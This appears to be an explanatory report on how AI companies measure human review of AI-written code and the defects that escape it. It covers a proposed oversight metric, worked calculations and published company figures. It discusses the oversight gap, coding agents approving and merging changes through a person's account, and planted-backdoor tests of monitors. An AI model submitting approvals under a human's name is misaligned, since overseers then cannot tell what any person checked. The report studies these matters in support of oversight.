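# Comparing AI companies' reports of human review and defects

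## What companies are asked to report about human review

In software development, human review means that a person examines a proposed change before it becomes part of a shared program. Teams use it to catch mistakes and to spread knowledge of how the program works. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, AI now writes most of the code, so review also gives people one of their remaining chances to check it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that, as of November 2026, its own AI system, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared code).

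AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to carry out parts of the work of developing AI, including writing code, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Companies publish figures on this when they choose to and, as Pistillo and colleagues complain, "each according to its own metrics". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics that companies could track. Metric #9 covers human review and the defects that get past it.

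### The path of a code change

A code change often starts when an engineer describes a task to a coding agent, an AI system that can edit files, run programs and use other tools over many steps without a person typing each command. The agent writes the code, tries it out, and opens a pull request, which is a proposed edit to the shared code that others can check before anyone accepts it. Automated tests then usually run on the proposal.

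A proposed change can then be reviewed. On GitHub, which hosts the code of many software teams, a reviewer can comment, approve, or request changes. If the reviewer requests changes, the author, human or agent, revises the proposal and asks for another review. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) reconstructed the histories of 29,585 pull requests from projects that use AI coding tools. They divide each history into phases (created, review, revision) and an ending, in which the change either merges or closes unmerged. A change can skip review and go straight from creation to merging unless an administrator has required an approval.

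After merging a change, a team still has to release the code to production, the live system that people or other programs depend on, though some teams automate this step. If a problem appears afterwards, the team usually removes the change, which is called a rollback. In AI development, a rollback may come too late. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that once a flaw has entered a trained model, the company may have to retrain the model to remove it, and may never detect the flaw at all.

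A person can review every one of these stages, or none of them after the request. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built an internal product with no hand-written code. The agent reviews its own change, asks other agents for further reviews, answers their comments and repeats the process until all the agent reviewers approve. People may read the pull request but don't have to, and agents often merge their own work. The engineers focus on setting priorities, writing acceptance criteria and validating outcomes. Lopopolo argues that this trade-off makes sense when agents produce far more than people can read, because fixing mistakes then takes little effort and waiting slows the work considerably. This is one team's experience with one product, and Lopopolo warns against assuming that agents could work as independently in a codebase without similar investment.

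Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes an automated Claude reviewer that checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge, while engineers direct and review the work. The engineers' "review" could mean reading the code line by line or looking at the result.

### Approval and review

An approval is a recorded permission to accept an output. Human review is a person's examination of the output, at any depth. Company controls that require review by a second person treat the approval as evidence of that examination, on the assumption that each account represents a person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) documents how that assumption failed at Bashi AI, a London financial-software startup with a three-person engineering team, where Manji is technical lead.

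In one ordinary change at Bashi, an engineer's account submitted a pull request of 922 changed lines, with markers of agent authorship. It passed the required automated test, and a script brought it up to date with the rest of the code. Another engineer's account then approved that final revision, the test passed again, and Manji's account merged the change 0.7 minutes later. GitHub stored the author's account, the approving account, the exact revision, the test result and the time of the merge. It did not store who decided to approve or merge, and such a record does not show what any person read.

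From 3 October 2026, every merge into the company's main code, except those by an automatic updating bot, had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of those 263 merges (27%), the only such approval was submitted by a coding agent through Manji's account. Sometimes the agent was passing on Manji's decision, and sometimes Manji had left the decision to the agent. Manji kept no record of which approvals were which, and the two kinds look identical on GitHub.

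A three-person team is weak evidence about practice at a large AI company, but the problem comes from what the platform stores, so any company that counts approvals on a similar platform would have it too. Chung and Hassan found the same limit from outside. When automation executes a merge, the log records the executor but not who made the decision. An approval also no longer has to come from a person's account. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let GitHub's AI system, Copilot, submit approvals that count toward the required number, although the option is off by default. When Copilot itself writes a change, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the approval of the person who asked for it does not count, and another reviewer has to approve it. Bashi's evidence suggests that this requirement may only ensure approval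 from another account, not from another person.

A count of approvals can also be too low. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of how people review AI-written pull requests, cautions that a project's maintainers may inspect a change without leaving any comment. The count can therefore be higher or lower than the number of changes a person examined, and it doesn't measure review depth, meaning how thoroughly the person examined them. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that the human approval in a company's written rules may be perfunctory in practice. Bodkin and colleagues consider reading AI-written work insufficient and call approval without comprehension "meaningless".

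### What Metric #9 would record

Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, give Metric #9 the name "oversight effectiveness retrospectives". A company would go back over AI-generated outputs and record, for each one:

- whether a person reviewed it, and what kind of review that was;
- how far AI systems assisted the person with the review;
- a description of its defects, which include bugs, errors, security vulnerabilities, wrong settings and other problems of quality;
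- when each defect came to light: during review, after review but before production, or after production;
- how severe each defect was.

The outputs could be random samples of pull requests, of analyses of experimental data, and of logs from monitoring training runs. Training a large model takes many machines, and someone has to watch for signs of failure and sometimes step in. If an agent does the watching, a person can check its log like any other work, and an alarm that the agent overlooked would be a defect.

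Suppose an agent rewrites the code that loads training data. An engineer reads the agent's summary of the change, an AI reviewer reads the code, and the change merges and goes into use. Nine days later, somebody notices that the program skips some of the files. In its entry, the company would report that a human reviewed only the summary, that AI assistance was heavy, and that one bug was discovered after the change reached production, along with whatever severity the company assigns. The bug is an escaped defect because review missed it and it was still there when the company accepted the change.

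The company would use these entries to report the proportion of outputs with defects and the time taken to discover them, each broken down by severity. It would not report review coverage, the share of outputs that received at least one human review, though it could calculate this from the same entries. The proposal is slightly inconsistent about the breakdown. The full description breaks the figures down by severity, while the paper's summary table breaks the defect rate down by level of oversight. A reader who wants to know whether closely reviewed code turns out better than skimmed code needs the version in the table. The description also doesn't set an observation window, the period after acceptance during which newly discovered defects still count.

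### The oversight gap

Why count defects in order to learn about oversight? Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI R&D as two things together: understanding the process, and exercising informed control over it, for instance by checking AI-generated outputs for errors. What they ultimately care about is the difference between the oversight that the work needs and the oversight that takes place:

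oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

They distinguish both terms from oversight capacity, which means the expertise, staff time and tools that a company could use. A company may have plenty of capacity and still skip the checking, either to save money or through negligence.

Automation could widen or narrow the gap. Agents that write code give researchers more time for checking and leave logs that are easier to inspect than a colleague's thinking, and more capable systems may make fewer mistakes. But agents also produce more code and experiments per hour to check, people who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors in it, and companies may employ fewer researchers. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck of AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude generates it. A company in that position can slow down,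 review less closely, or delegate review to other AI systems. Reviewing less closely or delegating could widen the gap, depending on how many more defects get through.

Metric #9 is meant to track the gap between the oversight outputs need and the oversight they get. A defect that reaches production indicates that an output needed more checking than it got, so a rising share of outputs with defects suggests that the gap is widening. If the company has kept its level of oversight constant, the rise also suggests that outputs need more oversight because they have become more error-prone. But constant oversight is hard to establish. If engineers drift from careful reading to skimming and their work is still recorded as "human review", defects would rise and the engineers might blame the AI system.

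Chan and colleagues don't try to settle how much oversight is right, since people weigh its downsides differently. They focus on changes in demand for oversight rather than its absolute level, which makes the metric better suited to tracking one company over time than to ranking companies against each other. Several of its likely users would still want to compare companies.

### Who would use a comparison

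Company managers have to judge whether human review is keeping pace with the agents' output, and whether to invest more in safety research and oversight. A competitor's figures, measured the same way, would help them tell an ordinary defect rate from an alarming one. Chan and colleagues say policymakers may have to decide what reporting to require, whether to mandate a minimum of human involvement in AI R&D, and how to set regulatory thresholds. A legislature considering whether to require human review for some class of changes would want to know whether companies that review more have fewer escaped defects, but it can't learn this if companies use "review" to mean different activities.

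Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, focus on more urgent decisions. They want governments to have comparable information on how far companies have delegated review to AI agents before those governments draw up contingency plans and containment protocols, issue emergency orders, or try to pace the development of the most advanced systems. A post presenting the GovAI paper to general readers, also titled *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, adds that public understanding of these trends will shape what people expect of governments and companies.

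### Obstacles to comparison

Chan and colleagues say that results from different companies may not be comparable because companies may define defects and human review inconsistently. Their example for human review is "quick glance vs. detailed audit".

Defects are easier to compare than review when the output is code, because almost anyone would call a program that crashes on ordinary input defective. Reasonable people may disagree over what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and a defect may not be found until long after publication. Analyses of experimental data are probably closer to papers than to programs, since two careful researchers can differ over whether a missing comparison was an error or a choice. The proposed entry has space for the kind of review but no fixed categories, so each company would describe its review in its own words unless people agreed on a scale first.

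Even a single company's figures need careful interpretation. Many outputs mix human and AI work, so the company has to know which parts the AI system wrote. Chan and colleagues point to a labelling standard that Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, has proposed. A company can count only the defects it finds, and it will find more if it searches more thoroughly. Its tests and monitoring may also catch human mistakes more readily than AI mistakes.

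Pistillo and colleagues propose that testers plant known flaws among the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Because the testers know how many flaws they planted, they can count the ones nobody finds. Pistillo and colleagues also propose tracking how long people take to review and fix what the monitors flag. They accept that the planted-flaw results would plausibly overstate detection in real work, because reviewers who suspect a test behave differently. The test also doesn't measure how many defects ordinary work contains, which a retrospective can at least begin to estimate.

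Bodkin and colleagues raise two other objections to Metric #9. It is a lagging indicator, so defects show up only after the thinly reviewed work is already in use, and nobody has said what value should make a company stop. Chan and colleagues concede that many of their metrics lag. The missing threshold is an omission, but it concerns what to do with the figures, and a regulator could hardly apply one threshold to several companies whose figures meant different things.

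Of the metrics that Chan and colleagues recommend to companies for tracking oversight, they rate Metric #9 as requiring the most effort. It needs a system that tags outputs and tracks their defects, and a regular schedule for analysing the data. A company could more easily start by surveying staff on AI's role in high-stakes decisions, tracking how researchers spend their time, or listing what agents may do without permission. Companies also have a reason to delay, since the results could expose weak oversight. Metric #9 is not among the four metrics that Chan and colleagues identify as promising candidates for governments that want to set up confidential reporting.

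## How definitions change the figures: a worked calculation

A company that lets more defects through than a competitor can still report fewer of them, if the two define review and defects differently. Four quantities are enough to show how. Let N be the number of code changes in a period, p the share of changes with a defect, r the share of defects that reviewers catch, and s the share of escaped defects that surface within the observation window and meet the company's definition of an escape. For simplicity, each defective change contains one defect. Then:

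- defects in all the changes = Np
- defects found in review = Npr
- escaped defects = Np(1 − r)
- reported escapes = Np(1 − r)s

A company knows N and can count the defects found in review and the reported escapes. It can't observe p, r or s directly, and two counts aren't enough to determine three unknowns. Suppose a company with 1,000 changes reports 20 defects found in review and 20 escapes. Its changes might contain 40 defects, of which reviewers catch half and the company later notices all the rest. They could also contain 100 defects, of which reviewers catch 20 and the company later notices a quarter of the other 80.

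### Two invented companies

In this invented example, companies A and B each merge 1,000 changes that contain 100 defects in total. Engineers at A review their changes in detail, and engineers at B glance at theirs. Both companies call this human review.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported review coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Share of defects caught in review (r) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| What the company counts as an escape | Any defect found within 90 days | A rollback within 14 days |
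| Share of escaped defects counted (s) | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Defects found in review | 70 | 20 |
| Reported escapes | 24 | 20 |
| Defects that truly escaped | 30 | 80 |

B let through 80 defects and A only 30, but ranking the companies by reported escapes puts B slightly ahead. B's coding agents also seem to make fewer mistakes, because B reports 40 defects in total and A reports 94.

B can get this result without hiding anything. Perhaps half of its escaped defects surface within 14 days, and its engineers roll back the change in half of those cases and fix the other half with a further change. That leaves a quarter of the escaped defects in the count.

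The ranking reverses whenever the ratio of A's s to B's is larger than the ratio of B's true escapes to A's. Here, B has about 2.7 times as many true escapes (80/30), but A counts a share of its escapes that is 3.2 times as large (0.8/0.25). If both companies used A's definition, with s at 0.8, A would report 24 escapes and B would report 64. Under B's definition, with s at 0.25, A would report about 8 and B would report 20. Either definition ranks the companies correctly, so for ranking, using the same window matters more than which window they use. A very short window would still leave few defects to compare and would miss those that take months to surface.

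A company might instead publish the share of its known defects that reviewers caught, which is r / (r + (1 − r)s). A would report 74% and B 50%, when the true shares are 70% and 20%. The order is right, but B looks much better than it is. The reported share also rises as a company notices fewer of its escaped defects. If B noticed only 4 of its 80, it would report 83% and rank above A.

### Companies that search harder find more

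Even with identical windows, s depends on how hard a company looks for problems after it accepts a change. Hospitals have the same problem when they report blood clots after surgery, a standard measure of quality of care. *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) compared 2,786 US hospitals by how often they scanned surgical patients for clots. The quarter of hospitals that scanned least ran 32 scans per 1,000 patients and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000. The quarter that scanned most ran 167 and recorded 13.5.

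Doctors also order more scans when they suspect more clots, so some of that difference could be real. But hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality gave preventive treatment slightly more often and still recorded more clots, 6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8, which is easier to explain if better hospitals look harder. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of research on bowel surgery, warns that recorded rates of infection after surgery can also rise artificially when hospitals start actively looking for cases among patients who have gone home. A software company's recorded defect rate would rise in the same way if it extended its observation window or added monitoring.

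The additional cases may be less serious, however. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* pooled studies of patients with brain injuries. Where doctors scanned patients only when they had a reason to, 5.5% of patients had a recorded clot. The figure was 15.1% in a group scanned routinely on day seven and 20.7% in a group scanned twice a week. These were different groups of patients, so scanning may not explain the whole difference. The review adds that routine scanning consistently finds more clots in the deep veins without reducing the number that reach the lungs. Similarly, a company that searches its code thoroughly will probably find many minor defects, and a simple total would make the company look worse for finding them.

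### Severity, units and catches

A severity cut-off, which excludes minor defects, would deal with this if companies set it at the same level. Suppose that a fifth of the escaped defects at both A and B are severe, and that both companies now count for 90 days with s at 0.8. If A reports every defect and B reports only severe ones, A reports 24 and B about 13. If both report only severe ones, A reports about 5 and B still reports 13, so a difference in cut-off alone can reverse the ranking. Companies would also have to agree on what "severe" means. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected security flaws from nine software projects. They used the projects' own security labels to help decide what to include, but did not treat them as a common scale of severity.

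The unit a company counts also changes the rate. Say two teams each finish 200 tasks, write 100,000 lines of code and let 50 defects through. One team submits five small changes per task and the other submits a single large one. The first team reports 5 escaped defects per 100 changes and the second reports 25, although both let through one defect for every four tasks. Counting lines would give both teams a rate of 0.5 defects per 1,000 lines, but it would favor longer code. If one team's agent wrote twice as many lines to do the same tasks with the same number of defects, that team's rate would halve.

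Review coverage also depends on the unit. A team that reviews 900 of its 1,000 changes has 90% coverage, counted by change. If the reviewed changes average 100 lines and the unreviewed ones average 1,000, people have reviewed only 47% of the lines.

Real changes can also contain more than one defect, so a company has to decide whether to count defects or defective changes. The 265 defects that Yang and colleagues collected came from 254 changes. If a reviewer finds one of two defects in a change, the company could record a catch, a miss or one of each.

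The catch rate also depends on what counts as a catch. Yang and colleagues gave each of the 265 flawed changes to eight AI models and counted a catch only if the model explained what caused the flaw. The models caught 63% on average. In about two thirds of the misses, the model had reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. Counting those as catches would raise the average to about 88%. The stricter definition is more useful for judging review, because an engineer who receives the wrong explanation may fix the wrong thing.

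### When risky changes get closer review

One remedy for the problem with A and B is to sort changes by review depth and report an escape rate for each level, much as Chan and colleagues do in their summary of Metric #9. Readers could then see that B only glances at its changes, but they still couldn't tell whether detailed review works, because a sensible company gives its riskiest changes the closest review.

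Take another invented company, where 20% of risky changes and 3% of routine changes have a defect. As before, detailed review catches 70% of defects and a glance catches 20%. The share of changes that still have a defect after review is p(1 − r):

| | Detailed review | Glance |
|---|---|---|
| Risky changes | 6% | 16% |
| Routine changes | 0.9% | 2.4% |

Detailed review has the lower escape rate in both rows. But if the company reviews all its risky changes in detail and only glances at its routine ones, it observes only the 6% and 2.4% rates. Its report would then suggest that defects are more than twice as likely to escape after detailed review as after a glance. A manager who relied on that comparison might replace detailed review with a glance, which would raise the escape rate among risky changes from 6% to 16%.

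Random assignment would solve this. If the company chose at random which changes got detailed review, each level of review would receive the same mix of risky and routine work. With equal numbers of risky and routine changes, 11.5% would have a defect. The escape rate would be about 3.5% after detailed review and 9.2% after a glance, and the difference would reflect the review itself. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies examine random subsets of their outputs. This would give a fair picture of a company's work, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because the risky changes in the sample would still have been reviewed more closely.

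Few companies would want to give risky changes only a glance for the sake of an experiment. They could instead randomly select some routine changes for detailed review and compare them with the routine changes that got a glance. In this example, the escape rates would be 0.9% with detailed review and 2.4% with a glance. The companies would learn how much detailed review helps with routine changes, but would have to assume that it helps similarly with risky ones.

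Risk adjustment is easier to carry out but less reliable. The company would group changes by features that predict defects, such as their size or the part of the program they touch, and compare levels of review only within each group. To compare two companies, an analyst could then apply each company's escape rates to the same mix of risky and routine work, so that neither looks worse for taking on harder projects. The company has to record the features before review begins, because reviewers who find a bug may decide afterwards that the change was risky. Each group also has to include changes that received different levels of review, or there is nothing to compare. If engineers choose detailed review because of signs of risk that nobody records, the comparison will still make it look less useful than it is.

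Neither method corrects for differences in s. Bilimoria and colleagues compared clot rates that were already adjusted for differences in patients' risk, but not for how hard hospitals looked for clots.

### Estimating missed defects from two reviews

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many defects reviewers missed without waiting for them to surface. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark them and release them, then check how many animals in a second catch have marks. If most do, the population is probably small.

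Two reviewers can do the same with defects. Suppose one finds 40 defects in a set of changes, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 20 of the second reviewer's 30 defects, or two thirds. If that reviewer found two thirds of all the defects, and this came to 40, there must be 60 in total. Between them the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different defects, so they missed an estimated 10. In general:

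estimated total = (found by one reviewer × found by the other) / found by both

This also gives an estimate of r for each reviewer, here 67% for the first and 50% for the second. A company wouldn't have to publish details of its defects. As *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out, three totals are enough: the defects that only the first reviewer found (20 here), those that only the second found (10), and those that both found (20).

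Both reviewers must examine the same version of the change. If the author fixes the defects on one reviewer's list before the other starts, the lists can't overlap. Someone also has to recognise when two differently worded comments describe the same defect. If they failed to match 5 of the 20 shared defects, the estimate would rise from 60 to 80. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which discusses the method while studying links within a computer-checked proof, describes a similar problem in ecology. Errors in genetic testing can make one animal look like two, and the resulting "ghost" animals are never recaptured, which inflates the estimate.

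Chance affects the estimate of total defects most when reviewers find few of them. If A and B each had another engineer of similar ability repeat every review, each reviewer at A would find 70 of the 100 defects, and the two would be expected to have 49 in common. One more or one fewer in common would change the estimate by about 2. At B, each reviewer would find 20, with only 4 expected in common. The estimate would be 133 if they had 3 in common and 80 if they had 5.

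### How well the estimates hold up

Software engineers have used versions of this method since the 1970s. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces it to Harlan Mills, who planted artificial defects in a program and used the share that testers found to estimate the number of real ones. Mills had to assume that planted and real defects are equally easy to find. Later critics argued that planted ones are much easier to find, which would make the estimate too low. The planted-flaw tests that Pistillo and colleagues propose for AI companies would have the same weakness if used to estimate the number of ordinary defects.

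Stephen Eick and colleagues applied the overlap method to inspections of software designs in the early 1990s. They didn't know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. Briand and colleagues tested the method more strictly, using inspections by NASA professionals of documents that set out what a program should do. A 17-page description of a cash machine, for example, had 29 known defects. The researchers formed every possible group of two or more inspectors and compared each group's estimate with the true number.

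The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the formulas tested was accurate enough to rely on. With four or five, the best formulas were typically off by 5% to 16%. These formulas account for some defects being harder to find than others, which the simple calculation above does not. A company would rarely put four people on one code change, so it could realistically use that many reviewers only for a small sample of changes.

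A fixed correction doesn't solve the problem of underestimation. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001), Briand, El-Emam and colleagues tried adjusting the estimates by the average error from other inspections, and found that this had limitations both in theory and in their data. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that capture-recapture underestimates, and had more success when they separated defects that many inspectors found from those that few found. Their inspectors were looking for spelling and grammar mistakes, though, which may not behave like software faults.

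### Shared blind spots

The simple formula assumes that the reviewers are independent, so one reviewer is no more likely to find a defect if the other found it. This assumption fails if some defects are obvious to everyone and others are hard for everyone. The lists then overlap heavily, and the estimate is too low. Suppose the changes in the earlier example contained 100 defects, and 40 of them involved a part of the system that neither reviewer understood. The reviewers could still find 40 and 30 of the remaining 60, with 20 in common. The formula would still give a total of 60, which implies 10 missed defects, but the reviewers would have missed 50.

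Reviewers can also break the assumption by reading each other's comments. If they repeat what they read, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low, while leaving out anything a colleague has already mentioned has the opposite effect. Eick and colleagues avoided this by having inspectors search separately before they met. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (Chun, 2006) proposed a formula that allows for correlation between inspectors, and it did better than traditional ones in a numerical analysis. But no formula can estimate the number of defects that no reviewer listed without further assumptions about those defects.

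Running four or more AI reviews of the same change is cheap, but AI reviewers seem to miss many of the same flaws. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 sol found 202 of the 265 known flaws and its predecessor GPT-5.6 sol found 148, with 144 in common. The capture–recapture estimate from those figures is a total of about 208 flaws. The two models found 206 between them, so the estimate implies that they missed only about 2, but they missed 59.

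Two models from the same company are a hard test for the method, but eight models from five companies also all missed the same 23 flaws. If their misses had been independent, the expected number would have been below one. Yang and colleagues can't tell whether the cause was the difficulty of the flaws, similar training data, or their own grading method. One of the eight models, Claude Opus 5.5, found six of the 23 when run in a more elaborate security-review system, at about ten times the usual cost. This suggests that changing how a reviewer works can expose some defects that adding similar reviewers would not.

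Human reviewers may become less independent of each other as they rely more on AI. Two engineers who start from the same AI-written summary of a change are both likely to overlook a problem that the summary leaves out. Their lists of defects would agree closely, and the company would underestimate how many defects they had missed.

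## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published figures on how much of their work AI does and what people still do, but each figure counts something different. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D as a whole. The news site Engadget also reported the 26% figure, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

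OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Google announced in April 2026 that 75% of its new code was AI-generated and "approved" by engineers. In October, the news site Decrypt reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, still needed a person to steer or contribute.

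Anthropic also publishes two figures on defects, one for claude.ai, its chatbot's website, and one for Claude Code, its coding agent. The company estimates that automatic review of every change by Claude would have found about a third of the bugs that caused earlier incidents on claude.ai. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) report in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the share of merged changes the team had to roll back fell by more than 40% from June to September.

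| Figure | Unit counted | Human act counted, and its definition | Period | What the figure leaves out | Defects counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude wrote over 80% of merged code | Lines merged to production | None | May 2026 | Scripts and experimental code; some of Claude's lines | None |
| Anthropic: Claude "leads" 26% of AI R&D | R&D work | None directly; "leads" implies a supervising person | August 2026 | Work in which Claude has a smaller part | None |
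| OpenAI: over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks had an intervention | Tasks given to agents | Intervention, not defined in the text | Six months, to about July 2026 | Failed tasks and uncertain outcomes | None |
| Google: 75% of new code AI-generated and approved | New code | Approval by engineers | April 2026 | How closely the engineers looked | None |
| Google DeepMind: about 88% of changes needed a person | Code changes | Steering or contributing | Reported October 2026 | How much the person did | None |
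| Anthropic: AI review would have caught about a third of bugs | Bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai | None | Not stated | Bugs that caused no incident | Bugs behind incidents |
| Wang and co-authors: rollback share fell by over 40% | Merged changes to Claude Code | None | June to September 2026 | Problems fixed without a rollback | Rollbacks |

None of the seven figures gives the share of AI-written code that a person read.

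### Shares of AI-written code

Anthropic's figure of more than 80% is the share of lines of code merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have publicly given a higher estimate, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic calls the lower figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines, and because some of the lines it can't attribute to Claude weren't written by people either, such as code that other programs generate automatically.

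These choices can change the result as much as months of progress. Suppose a company merges 1,000 lines and attributes 800 of them to its AI system. Of the other 200, conventional programs generated 100, the AI system wrote 30 that the tracking missed, and people typed 70. The company could report 80%. It could also exclude the 100 program-generated lines, count the 30 missed ones and report 92% (830 of 900). Anthropic's later figure of more than 90% of code merged in November 2026 therefore measures growth since May only if the company counted the same way both times. The Claude Code team also reports about 90%, but for its own product, which has a separate codebase.

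The volume of code is more relevant to human review than the share written by AI, because a high share is compatible with any amount of review. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But if engineers had spent the same number of hours reading code in both periods, they would have had an eighth as much time per line in the second quarter of 2026.

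### "Approved" and "reviewed" at Google

Google's April figure does refer to human approval, which some press reports changed to "reviewed". As at Bashi AI, an approval doesn't show that anyone read the code. Google could check approvals against its own logs, but it would need other evidence to show that the code was reviewed.

Google Cloud describes a team spread across time zones whose reviewers approve a change on condition that it passes its tests, which saves a twelve-hour wait. Each change comes with an AI-generated summary of what it alters, what it might break and how risky it is, so that reviewers don't get lost in the lines of code. The team has also stopped correcting the style of disposable agent-written code, and it reports "approval fatigue" from a constant stream of small approvals. An approval from this team doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code closely or read only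 the summary.

The Google DeepMind figure concerns people steering an agent before or during the work, not approving the result at the end. An engineer could steer an agent through a change without reading the final code, or leave the agent alone and then read every line. The two Google figures don't conflict, because an AI system can write all the code in a change that a person steered. The other 12% of changes needed no steering or contribution, but someone may still have reviewed them.

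### Interventions and success rates

For its figure, OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether an agent succeeded at what a researcher asked. "Researcher" means any member of the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI sorts the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. It takes the interventions as evidence that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks.

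The text doesn't define "intervention". The word could cover only corrections of the agent's mistakes, or it could also cover answers to the agent's questions, permission to run a command, and new requests that the researcher thought of halfway through. Under the broader meaning, an agent that asked for permission more often would have a higher intervention rate even if it made no more mistakes.

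Anthropic reports that the rate at which its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude mid-task has fallen steadily for a year, including on the most complex and open-ended tasks. As evidence, it gives the success rate of Claude Code sessions. Another instance of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success only if Claude clearly completed the user's tasks without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic notes that changes in the mix of work can move the rate in the short term.

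OpenAI and Anthropic therefore seem to define success differently. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, finish 40 without correction and 45 after a correction, and fail at 15. If corrections count as interventions, OpenAI's method gives a success rate of 85%, with interventions in 53% of the successes. Anthropic's method gives a success rate of 40% for the same work. A direct comparison of the two success rates would make one company's agents look about twice as good.

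Neither measure covers human review of the finished work. An intervention shows that a person was paying attention at some point, but a falling rate could mean either that agents are making fewer mistakes or that people are watching less closely. Researchers have more agent work to watch. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

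### Epoch AI's tasks and scale

Companies could compare their figures more easily if they divided up the work in the same way. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, proposes a way to do this. The paper takes its name from O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy by the tasks they involve. O*NET's own entries are too broad for this purpose. For example, one task of a computer scientist is to analyse problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software.

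Epoch AI's taxonomy has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the cycle of research:

- **Decide** what to work on and where to put resources.
- **Design** research ideas and engineering specifications.
- **Build** code and datasets.
- **Run** training and tests, and keep hardware and deployed models working.
- **Analyse** experiments, models and outside work.
- **Communicate** findings and decisions.

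The categories have subcategories. "Run", for instance, includes monitoring a training run, catching problems as they emerge and getting the run back on course. Epoch AI's researchers split a task when they thought AI would automate two parts of it at very different times.

They then rated how far current AI systems automate each task, on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
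|---|---|---|
| 0. Not used | Nothing useful | The whole task |
| 1. Marginal | Helps occasionally, for instance by looking things up | The task, much as before |
| 2. Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
| 3. Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and put the parts together |
| 4. Leads | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct course and approve outputs |
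| 5. Autonomous | Does the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

The levels describe automation but also imply a change in how people check the work. People "review" everything at level 2 and "approve" outputs at level 4. The scale doesn't specify how closely they check at either level. A researcher who audits every output and one who accepts them all after a glance could both rate a task at level 4.

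Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. It describes the list as a first attempt, based on a literature review and brainstorming. It also points out that future AI systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of today's human tasks would miss.

Anthropic's word "leads" matches level 4. Under Epoch AI's definition, people still supervise, correct and approve the work in that 26%, so it is not the share of research done without people. It also isn't comparable with the 12% of Google DeepMind's changes that needed no human steering or contribution, which is closer to level 5. A level 4 task in which a person corrected the agent's course would fall in Google DeepMind's other 88%.

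Any share of "work" also depends on how the company weights the tasks. Suppose AI leads 15 of a company's 60 tasks. If each task counts equally, the share is 25%. If the company instead weights tasks by time, and researchers used to spend half their time on those 15, the share is 50%.

OpenAI instead uses the taxonomy's categories to sort its coding agents' tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, by the type of work they served. In January 2026, most tokens were used for research and infrastructure code. By August, use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the total.

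Token counts can't be converted into levels of automation. An agent might write millions of tokens of code while an engineer directs every step, which would be level 2 or 3, but use only a page to decide which experiment to run, which could be level 4 or 5. Planning may take up few of OpenAI's tokens because agents rarely do it or because plans are short. Both companies use terms that appear in Epoch AI's proposal, but OpenAI reports how much text its agents processed in each category, while the other company reports the share of work at a given level. To get a common figure, both would have to rate the same tasks and weight them the same way.

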